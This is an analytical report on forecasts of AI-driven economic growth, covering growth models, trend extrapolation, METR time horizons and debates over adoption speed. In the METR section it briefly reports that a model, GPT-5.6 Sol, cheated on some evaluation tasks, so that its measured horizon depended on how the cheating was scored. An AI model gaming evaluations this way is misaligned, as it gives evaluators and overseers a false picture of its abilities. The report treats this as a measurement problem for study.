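Davidson puts the chance of sufficiently advanced AI arriving this century at more than 30%, and the chance that it would then cause explosive growth at more than a third, for an overall probability of more than 10%. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth at about even. Their models of growth are much the same as his, so the estimates differ mostly because of different judgements about AI and bottlenecks. Economists in a survey that Davidson cites were far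 more conservative, expecting income per person to grow by an average of 2.1% a year until 2100. Every one of them thought it at least 90% likely that the average would stay below 5%. However, the survey showed them growth rates only for 1900 to 2000 and did not mention AI.

### Why Acemoglu's estimate is so low

Daron Acemoglu, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by a total of no more than 0.66% over ten years. He reasoned that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, that firms would find it worth using in about 23% of those within the decade, and that it would cut costs in those tasks by about 14%. Multiplying the three gives roughly 0.66%.

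Forecasts range from gains of about this size to explosive growth. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gap largely to different assumptions about the technology. AI researchers anticipate systems that can do almost any intellectual task, whereas most economists do not, and the low estimates are based only on models about as capable as GPT-4. Acemoglu's inputs therefore look too low now, but his method would not produce explosive growth even with much higher ones. If AI affected half of all tasks, firms used it for all of them, and it halved their cost, productivity would rise by 25% over the decade, or an extra 2.3% a year.

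Acemoglu's calculation counts the savings from using AI in existing work but leaves out the loop in which AI does research and the results make further research faster. He set such effects aside because he did not expect them within ten years. His estimate and Davidson's argument are compatible because they concern AI systems with very different abilities.

Based on trends when they wrote, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that if AI came to match human researchers, the amount of research it could do would grow about 25-fold a year, compared with about 4% for human research effort. The cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run models was growing about 2.5-fold.

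They then ask how much research it would take to fit a century of technological progress into ten years. Researchers working at the same time often duplicate each other's work, so progress ten times as fast would take about 21 times the effort at first. Effort would then have to grow by 40% a year, ten times the usual rate, as ideas became harder to find. After ten years it would be about 620 times its original level. Even in their conservative scenario, in which growth in research effort slows to fivefold a year, effort rises ten-million-fold in a decade, enough for over 300 years of progress.

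This is far more than they need, but it assumes that thinking can substitute for experiments, and a drug trial takes time however many researchers analyse it. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could design better experiments, reuse old data and rely more on simulation. They also try a more pessimistic formula, in which each doubling of effort adds the same small amount to the rate of progress. The ten-million-fold increase in effort then makes progress only about thirteen times as fast, even before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that under this formula a century of progress in a decade is no longer clearly achievable. The estimate therefore depends more on how much AI researchers could achieve without waiting for physical experiments than on how many of them there could be.

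### Signs of the loop in 2026

If AI were speeding up its own development, the effect should appear in AI research before it appeared in the wider economy. The evidence from Google DeepMind is mixed. In October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal index of AI capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said that AI's help in building newer models was a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

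The two statements could both be true. If ideas in AI are getting harder to find, a company might need increasing help from AI just to keep progress steady, much as chip makers needed 18 times as many researchers. AI would then already be part of the loop without yet making it accelerate. Kavukcuoglu may instead have been describing a change since October. Neither statement came with enough data to tell which explanation is right.

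In the wider economy, growth has been fast but not unusual. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate of 25 November (Axios, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, November 2026). Part of that growth came from investment in AI. Building a data centre adds to output even if its AI never makes anyone more productive, so output per hour is a better test. It grew 2.1% over the year, a rate at the low end of the range for the previous two years (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, November 2026).

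Official statistics can understate productivity early in an investment boom because they miss some of the spending on software and on reorganising work. In the United States, they may understate productivity growth by as much as 1.6 percentage points a year. Adding all of that would bring growth to 3.7%, which would be impressive but far from explosive. These figures are evidence against an economic explosion already being under way, but weaker evidence about the 2030s, because automated research could speed up before firms have had time to use the results.

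### How much precedent still contributes

Davidson accepts that in one sense he is claiming "this time is different", since research on AI would have to yield far more than research has on average over the past century. But he also sees his view as expecting a return to normal in another sense, because for most of history more output led to more workers.

The two loops are only partly alike. Children grow up slowly and have much the same abilities as their parents, whereas engineers can copy an AI system at once and make the next version more capable. But an AI system needs chips and power stations, and people may not want to hand every task to it. Roodman estimated his scale effect of 0.55 from thousands of years of human history, so there is little reason to expect it to hold for an economy of AI workers.

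The argument for explosive growth does not depend on the people-and-ideas loop. Erdil and Besiroglu find the basic case persuasive even if their theory turns out to be a poor account of economic history, because ordinary growth models also predict explosive growth once machines can replace workers cheaply enough. The forecast then depends much less on the dispute over population in the year 1 than on what an AI worker costs, which tasks it can do and how quickly firms can put it to work. Growth has risen more than tenfold before, and the loop offers a reason why it might do so again. The best evidence on whether AI will meet the conditions for this comes from measurements of the technology itself.

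## Extrapolating measured trends in technology and AI

Researchers have measured AI closely for less than a decade, so forecasts that extrapolate from those measurements rely on a short record and assume that the recent rate of change will continue. Economists and engineers have tested the same kind of forecast on dozens of other technologies, and their results give a rough idea of how far ahead one can trust such forecasts.

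### How well other technologies have kept to their trends

Gordon Moore of Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Forecasters now use "Moore's law" more broadly to mean that the cost of a technology falls by the same percentage each year. The main alternative is Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aeroplanes in 1936. Under Wright's law, cost falls by the same percentage each time cumulative production doubles, however long the doubling takes.

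Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested Wright's law, Moore's law and four others on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They used hindcasting, which means making a forecast using only the data available at a past date, then comparing it with what happened. Wright's law forecast most accurately, with Moore's law close behind.

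Moore's law and Wright's law performed similarly because production usually grew exponentially. If cumulative production grows at rate g, and cost is proportional to production raised to the power −w, then cost falls at the constant rate w × g, as Moore's law predicts. Their predictions differ only when production growth changes. If g halves, Wright's law predicts that cost will fall half as fast, while Moore's law predicts no change. It is similarly unclear whether AI progress would slow if growth in computing power slowed, because AI's abilities have improved while the computing power behind them grew exponentially.

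Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, calculated how large the errors should be when forecasters extrapolate a technology's past cost trend. They assumed that the logarithm of cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock (a random walk with drift). The forecaster averages the last m yearly changes and uses that average to project the logarithm of cost τ years ahead.

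The forecast can miss because new shocks arrive. If K is the typical size of a shock, each year adds K² to the variance of the error. The forecast can also miss because the average itself is wrong, since it comes from only m changes. Its variance is K²/m, and extending it for τ years multiplies that by τ². Together:

variance of the error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The table shows the results for m = 6. The last column gives the one-standard-deviation error for K = 0.15, the value for solar panels.

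| Years ahead (τ) | From new shocks (τ) | From the uncertain rate (τ²/m) | Sum | Typical error in the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | a factor of 1.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 16.7 | 26.7 | a factor of 2.2 |

New shocks cause most of the forecast error at three years, but by ten years uncertainty about the trend's rate of change contributes more. The two contribute equally when the forecast covers as many years as the data.

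Real forecasts did worse than this. A forecaster with six years of changes must also estimate K from them, which multiplies the expected squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3), or 5/3. Even after that adjustment, squared errors in about 6,400 hindcasts on 53 technologies were roughly twice as large as expected, because each year's rate of progress tended to resemble the previous year's. With both corrections, the typical error for a technology like solar panels is a factor of about 1.8 at three years and 4 at ten. Beyond about 11 years, progress also tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

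Farmer and Lafond arrived at the 53 technologies by starting with 66 and dropping 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including crude oil and nuclear power. The cost of nuclear electricity had risen about 14% a year. A forecaster partway through the period could not have known which technologies would fail this test, so the results understate the risk that improvement stops.

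Even so, the method has passed at least one test since publication. Solar panels cost 82 cents per watt in 2013, and Farmer and Lafond's trend implied about 27 cents by 2024. The price fell to around 10 cents, below the forecast but inside their 95% range.

They also found that the technologies that improved fastest had the largest shocks. AI's unusually fast improvement is therefore no reason to expect its trend to be unusually regular.

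### Computing power and test scores

The longest-running AI trends are in inputs such as computing. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six. The largest training run it lists, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations. These figures don't measure results, since a badly designed model can use as much computing as a good one.

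The supply of AI chips is growing more slowly. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months, according to Epoch AI. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Chip sales reflect how much companies expect AI to earn, and those expectations could be wrong.

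Raw computing power is also an incomplete measure of how much AI work the chips can do. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Test scores measure ability more directly, but they can change too abruptly to extrapolate. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like environments in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the leading models scored under 1%. By November, according to two articles by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

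Nobody could have predicted that curve from the scores available in March. Scores also cannot rise above 100%, so a plateau near that limit doesn't show whether AI has stopped improving. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) notes that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Companies don't pay anyone to solve puzzles like these, so the economic value of a higher score depends on whether the same skill is useful elsewhere.

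### METR's time horizons

The non-profit METR measures AI ability by how long tasks take people, because this scale has no fixed maximum. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

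chance of success = 1 / (1 + (T/H)^b)

where T is the human time for the task, H is the 50% horizon, and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* collects the results for recent models.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon (95% range) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
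| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the required reliability. For Claude Mythos Preview, the two horizons imply a b of about 0.8. If the same curve held at higher reliability, the model's 99% horizon would be about three and a half minutes. METR does not report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them.

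The choice of period matters as much here as it did for the world economy. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of about 196 days for 2019–2025 but 131 days for the years since 2023. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR researcher, describes a forecast from early 2026. It notes that the longer trend implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of that year, and that forecasts made only a month earlier already felt much too conservative.

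Projected forward from Claude Opus 4.5's 4.9 hours, the slower trend gives about 18 hours by late November 2026 and the faster one about 34. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports an actual figure close to a full working week, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The faster trend, based on a shorter and more recent period, gave the better forecast this time.

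Small differences in the growth rate produce large differences in forecasts over longer periods. METR's fit for the period since 2023 has a 95% range of 104 to 158 days for the doubling time. Starting from Claude Mythos Preview's 17.4 hours, three years of growth would lead to tasks of about one working year at the slowest rate in that range and about thirteen at the fastest. This spread corresponds to the τ² term of the error formula and doesn't include the effect of any new shocks.

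The measurements have also become less reliable as the models have improved. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the earlier set take people 16 hours or more, and METR warns that its figures above that length are unreliable. The estimates can also depend on how METR scores cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol had a horizon of about 11 hours if METR counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement.

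Multiplying the time a task takes people by the same factor may not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

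Leading models passed through that easy stretch in 2024, so the scale may account for part of the apparent speed-up that year. It cannot explain the rapid growth since, because horizons have been well above 30 minutes. Lewis (2026) argues more broadly in *General capability* that no scale exists on which one more unit always means the same improvement in AI, so neither "improving exponentially" nor "hitting the wall" has a firm meaning. This is a good reason not to treat time horizons as a measure of intelligence, but a forecaster predicting only when AI will complete week-long software tasks does not need such a scale.

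### From long tasks to economic effects

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people share METR's chart as evidence that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR itself gives several reasons an eight-hour horizon would not allow AI to automate all jobs. The people it times are new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day, so someone who knows the project would often be faster. Most of the tasks involve software, and a computer can check the answers, whereas most jobs involve dealing with other people and pursuing goals that can't be scored automatically.

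*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added more open-ended work to METR's tests. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One likely reason for these weak results is that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, works best when a computer can check success quickly.

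METR has also studied whether AI is speeding up AI research. It estimates that Anthropic's benchmark scores have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI had probably caused much of the gain, though METR had no decisive evidence. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

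Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounded, a naive extrapolation would reach superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation is naive because it extends a change in the rate of progress, and the evidence for that change covers about one year at one company. Even a constant rate is hard to estimate from so little data.

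### Schrittwieser's predictions

Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, made one of the clearest arguments from these curves in September 2025, in a blog post called *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. He compared people who dismissed AI because it still made mistakes with those who dismissed Covid-19 in early 2020 because there were still few cases. He relied on METR's time horizons and on GDPval, a test in which experts compare AI's work with that of professionals in 44 occupations. Since both had improved steadily, he thought it would be very surprising if progress suddenly stopped. He made three predictions:

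1. Models would be able to work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by the middle of 2026.
2. At least one model would match human experts across many industries before the end of 2026.
3. Models would frequently outperform experts on many tasks by the end of 2027.

On METR's measure, the first forecast came true about four months early, when Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of 12 hours. The forecast was cautious, since GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025 and horizons had to double only every six months to reach eight hours by the following summer. But as worded, his forecast went beyond what METR measures. A time horizon describes how hard a task is for people, not how long the AI works, and no model in the table above had a time horizon of even four hours at an 80% success rate.

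The forecast about human experts also came true early by the standard of GDPval. The best model won or tied just under half of its comparisons with experts when he wrote, and OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2 that December. But GDPval's assignments are well specified, and METR's later tests suggest that models still lag on work that requires judgement, so it is much less clear whether a model has matched experts in their actual jobs. His prediction for 2027 is not yet due.

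Schrittwieser deserves credit for stating dates and thresholds, and his method was more accurate than the common expectation of a slowdown. The two early successes support extending these trends for about a year, but they do not test a forecast for 2035.

### Tasks that AI cannot do yet

Forecasters can only fit a trend to tasks that AI already does to some extent. Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that forecasters who start from current abilities will therefore underestimate AI over periods of more than a few years. His example is a 2016 list by the computer scientist Andrew Ng of what AI could do. The list omitted programming, mathematics, reading comprehension and making images, all of which had become prominent uses by 2025.

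Erdil makes the same criticism of Acemoglu's low estimate of AI's economic effects. He finds the estimate reasonable for improved versions of existing language models ("LLMs, but better") but not for systems with new abilities. The later rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores, from close to zero to over 70% in eight months, is a good example of his point.

For tasks that AI cannot yet do, Erdil starts from the human brain. The brain performs perhaps 10^15 operations a second, or about 10^24 in total by the age of 30, and AI companies can already match both figures. They lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. He assumes that finding one will take between about 10^30 operations, the most that AI researchers may have used so far, and 10^45, a physical limit on what evolution could have used. He spreads the probability evenly over the powers of ten in between. A thousandfold increase in computing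 by 2030 covers three of those fifteen powers, which gives a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then, and he halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model.

The estimate depends on an upper limit that could be far too high and on an even spread that the data don't require. It is more useful for showing that human-level AI by 2030 was not far-fetched than for measuring its probability. Erdil's criticism of extrapolation is stronger than his alternative. He accepts that extrapolation is often the better method for tasks AI already does passably.

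### Exponentials and S-curves

Nothing grows exponentially for ever, and sceptics often suggest that AI is on the early part of an S-curve. The usual formula for one is the logistic:

y(t) = L / (1 + (L/y₀ − 1) × e^(−kt))

Here y₀ is the starting value, L is the ceiling, and k is the growth rate when y is far below the ceiling. The growth rate at any moment is k × (1 − y/L). When y is at 5% of the ceiling, the growth rate is only 5% below k, and it falls to half of k only when y reaches half the ceiling.

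The table compares three imaginary time horizons. Each starts at one hour and at first doubles about every four months.

| Time since start | Ceiling of 100 hours | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 16 months | 14 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 years | 39 | 60 | 64 |
| 3 years | 84 | 339 | 512 |
| 4 years | 98 | 804 | 4,096 |

After two years, the first curve is at 39 hours and the last is at 64, a difference too small to detect reliably with a measurement as uncertain as Claude Mythos Preview's. Yet the first curve is about to level off, while the last will grow another 64-fold in the next two years. This is why METR does not fit a logistic curve to its data. With only the left side of the curve, small changes in the measurements produce very different ceilings.

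Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued in a February 2026 preprint that METR's trend was an S-curve close to its plateau. Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) recounts that OpenAI and Anthropic released models on the same day that kept to the exponential trend, "effectively debunking the paper in real time". That conclusion was a little hasty, because the measured time horizon of one of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, could have been anywhere from 5 to 61 hours. Later results are better evidence against the predicted plateau, because by November models were completing week-long tasks and horizons were still doubling about every 3.6 months. A ceiling at several hundred hours would still fit the data.

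Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies level off, but argues that a new technology then takes over with a steeper S-curve, so the whole chain keeps growing exponentially. Modis sees a single S-curve instead and, as Fisher and Severini recount, replies that anything growing under competition eventually meets natural limits. Kurzweil answers that they disagree only about how long the levelling off will take. Their whole dispute is then about L, the curve's ceiling, which early data cannot determine.

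Modis estimated that internet use would level off at about 72%, but it has since reached about 92% in the United States. Ceilings are hard to estimate even in this unusually easy case, where a share of the population cannot exceed 100%. Nobody knows of a comparable maximum for the length of tasks that AI can complete.

AI's recent history gives some support to Kurzweil's chain of successive methods. Around the end of 2024, companies began to rely much more on reinforcement learning, which improved results in mathematics and programming beyond what larger training runs on text had achieved. But the chain continues only if a new method arrives each time an old one reaches its limits, and one such arrival does not show that the next will come in time.

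### Guessing how long the trend will last

One response is to apply the Lindy effect and expect the trend to continue for about as long as it has already lasted. METR's series starts in 2019, so exponential growth in time horizons has lasted about seven years and, by this rule, has a 70% chance of lasting another three. The chance is 57% if one counts only the faster growth since 2023.

These are reasonable starting points for someone who knows nothing else, but the rule gives strange results over longer periods. It gives even odds that growth will continue for another seven years. At a doubling time of 129 days, that would increase task length from a week to about 18,000 working years. METR could not time a person on a task that long, and few projects of that size count as a single task in METR's sense, because people can divide them up.

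The alternative is to look for an input that will run short, since a trend lasts only as long as its causes. This approach has already produced some premature warnings. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could keep expanding reinforcement learning at the same rate for only another year or two. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted on similar grounds that growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027. No slowdown had appeared by November 2026, but the prediction still has a year to come true.

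Another Epoch study, which Google DeepMind commissioned, was more optimistic. It concluded that companies could probably overcome, up to 2030, each of the bottlenecks in computing, electricity and data, according to Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025*.

Chips look like the most serious constraint after that. The computing power used for training has grown about fivefold a year, while the world's total computing capacity has grown only 2.6-fold. Leading companies' computing power has grown faster than the total because they have spent more and taken a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that they could hold a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend more directly on how many chips the world makes.

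Money is a similar limit. Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year on computing, and that spending has been quadrupling every year. After five more years at that pace, it would reach $41 trillion a year, more than a third of current world output.

Wright's law suggests what a slowdown might look like if time horizons depend on training compute rather than on the calendar. Horizons have doubled every 129 days while compute grew fivefold a year. If compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, like chip sales, the doubling time would lengthen to about 227 days, and horizons would grow about 28-fold in three years instead of 360-fold. Even with this large slowdown, models would go from week-long tasks to tasks of about seven months.

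This calculation leaves out better algorithms, which AI may increasingly supply. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the roughly doubled pace at Anthropic as evidence against the view that a shortage of computing power makes extra research labour nearly useless. He still thinks computing power could plausibly become the bottleneck later.

The recent rate of progress is probably the best single forecast of how AI will do over the next year or two on tasks that a computer can check. Forecasts for the 2030s should put more weight on trends in chips and money, because those are the hardest to sustain. Forecasts based on a limiting input have a poor record on timing, but they identify what to watch. If chip sales are still growing 2.5-fold a year and time horizons are still doubling every four months in 2029, computing will not have been the limit it now appears to be.

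## What earlier technologies suggest about the speed of AI's effects

An AI system that can do a week of programming changes the economy only once firms put it to work. Test scores and time horizons do not measure how long that takes, so forecasters often turn to the history of particular technologies. Electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity, and many people expect the same of AI. Others reply that AI lacks the features that delayed the effects of earlier technologies.

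### When an analogy carries over

Arguing by analogy means predicting that a feature that led to some result in a past case will lead to the same result in a new case that shares it. The number of similarities between the cases matters much less than whether they include the cause of the result. Electricity and AI both have uses in almost every industry, but that is not why electricity spread slowly. To conclude that AI will also spread slowly, one has to find out what held electricity back and show that it will hold AI back too.

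Even a long run of precedents can mislead if the new case differs in a relevant way. Until 1858, the fastest way to send a message from New York to London was by ship, which took over a week, as Grace (2020) recounts in *Discontinuous progress in history*. The first transatlantic telegraph cable avoided this delay because it carried messages without a ship, so a merchant who relied on centuries of experience would have been wrong to expect the next message to take a week.

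Many differences between AI and earlier technologies are not relevant to how quickly their effects arrive. AI reaches people over the internet, while electricity needed new wires, but this weakens the comparison only to the extent that installing the wires delayed electricity's effects.

### Electricity, computers and the J-curve

*The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, is the best-known study of the delay between electricity's introduction and its economic effects. Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station in 1882, yet electricity had little visible effect on productivity for nearly forty years. In 1899 electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share did not reach half until about 1920.

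In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to the machines. Owners who switched to electricity often replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts, which gained them little. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of production instead of crowding them around a shaft. To do this, they had to redesign their buildings, give workers more autonomy, and change how they hired and trained people. They learned how by experimenting. A factory that already ran well on steam was seldom worth scrapping before it wore out.

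Computers followed a similar path. In 1987 Robert Solow remarked that the computer age could be seen everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American output per hour had been growing by about 1.5% a year since the early 1970s. From the mid-1990s it grew by nearly 3% a year for about a decade, then slowed again.

A forecaster who uses computers as the model for AI is predicting that its effect will be small as well as late. Each prediction needs its own evidence. If AI doubled output per worker, it would add about 1.7 percentage points to annual growth if the doubling took forty years, and about 7 points if it took ten.

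The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson attribute part of the lag to mismeasurement, in a pattern they call the productivity J-curve. Suppose a company of 100 people produces $10 million of goods a year, and ten of them spend a year redesigning its work around AI. Output falls to $9 million with the same staff, so measured productivity falls by 10%. The ten people have produced a better way of working, but the national accounts mostly leave out its value. The next year everyone returns to ordinary work, and the new methods raise output to $12 million. Measured productivity rises by a third, although output is only a fifth higher than at the start. On a chart, the dip and the climb look like a J.

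After allowing for the intangible investment that went with computers and software, Brynjolfsson and his colleagues estimated that American total factor productivity in 2017 was almost 16% above the official level. Measured productivity can therefore be weak even if AI is useful. But a surge need not follow, because a company that spends a year on a useless redesign produces the same dip.

### AI as normal technology

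Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, built a general case for gradual change on precedents like these in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). "Normal" does not mean minor, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and they offer this as the median outcome, not a certainty. They separate four stages:

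- Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models.
- Innovation is the development of products that use those methods.
- Adoption is the decision of a person or firm to use a product.
- Diffusion is the wider process by which use spreads, and it may require firms, laws and social norms to change.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that developing AI methods, building applications and adopting them each have their own speed limit, so a sudden advance in methods need not have sudden effects. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned superhuman chess in hours by playing against itself, because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but the process took more than two decades because developers could expand their tests on real roads only as fast as safety allowed.

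Adoption can be just as slow when mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. One exception, a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, shows why caution can be sensible. It had seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, and by then the doctor no longer needs a warning.

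Replying to critics that September in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they noted that many readers had come to agree with them because OpenAI's GPT-5 was disappointing. They thought this was a mistake, because they predicted slow effects even if AI kept improving fast, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough would be evidence about whether they were right. They applied the same reasoning to AI that improves itself, because many of the limits on its effects lie outside the system. In a footnote, they conceded that they were more likely to be wrong if AI did start improving itself.

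By July 2026 that concession was more prominent. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" some discontinuity, such as self-improving AI, makes future effects look very different from past ones. He still argued that nothing a company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. The qualification is reasonable, but it makes the framework less useful for forecasting, since much of the dispute between the two sides is about whether such a discontinuity will come.

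*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, argues that although AI's effects may arrive gradually, at least at first, this does not show that AI belongs with earlier technologies. The objection is logically correct but less damaging than it sounds, because Narayanan describes AI as transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution. He too expects transformative AI by Karnofsky's original definition, but unlike most people who use the term, he expects it to take decades.

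The limits can also change. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still think that human and organisational change will set the pace. But they criticise people who point out that clinical trials take years and stop there. They want to ask whether regulators could make trials faster, for example by accepting more testing by computer simulation. If institutions can be reformed, the forty years that electricity took is a weaker guide to how long AI will take.

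### Why AI could spread faster

Some causes of the earlier delays are weaker for AI. Families had to save up for a personal computer, but most people who want to try a chatbot already own a device that runs it, and a company can release a new model to all its users in a day. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this but reply that access was only one of several barriers. People still have to learn what the product is good for and change how they work.

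AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the case for slow adoption rests on evidence from the most cautious users, whereas the boldest will determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital that buys a prediction tool needs meetings, a contract and training, but a doctor can type a treatment plan into ChatGPT without asking anyone. AI is general enough, and similar enough to a human assistant, to fit into existing work. This reply is strong where bold users can take business from cautious ones, but weaker where they can't, as in American air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks are well known.

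Electrification also suggests that AI's benefits are limited when firms fit it into their existing ways of working. The easiest way to adopt electricity was to replace a factory's steam engine with one large electric motor, and factory owners who did this gained little. A firm that gives each employee a chatbot and changes nothing else may see similarly small gains.

AI might help with its own adoption by writing the software that connects it to a firm's records, training staff or redesigning the work. The AI Futures Project expects superintelligent AI to also help its makers persuade governments to cut red tape. That would remove some barriers, but only after superintelligent AI arrives, which is itself in dispute. More modest help could start sooner, since programming is already among the things AI does best. However, much of the knowledge in a firm is not written down, and AI would have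 to learn it on the job, as a new employee does.

AI would differ most from earlier technologies if it replaced workers altogether. When factories electrified, people had to learn the new methods, and the supply of workers who already knew them was limited. A firm that could buy AI workers, each able to learn a job from the same documents and colleagues as a person, could expand without retraining anyone, or start from scratch with no old habits to change.

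The two sides agree on much of this. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint statement with three of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon surpasses people. They use "strong AGI" for systems that can do virtually everything at least as well as the best people, but faster and more cheaply. They agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. When AI takes over a task, the people who did it can usually move to another, and the remaining tasks will limit how much the whole process speeds up. Strong AGI would also be better than people at moving to new tasks, so the analogy with earlier technologies would fail if it came within a decade.

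They disagree about when, if ever, that will happen. The three forecasters' median dates were 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least fifty years. They think developers cannot build strong AGI in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from acting in the real world, and that this learning would be slow. A laboratory breakthrough that immediately worked well across unfamiliar jobs would therefore be strong evidence against their view. High test scores would not be strong evidence against it, because both sides expected AI to master most existing tests within a few years.

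### How many people use AI, and how much

People have adopted AI faster than the precedents would suggest. By August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, whereas personal computers took three years to reach 20%. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reports 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, about one person in seven worldwide. Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users soon afterwards, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (October 2026).

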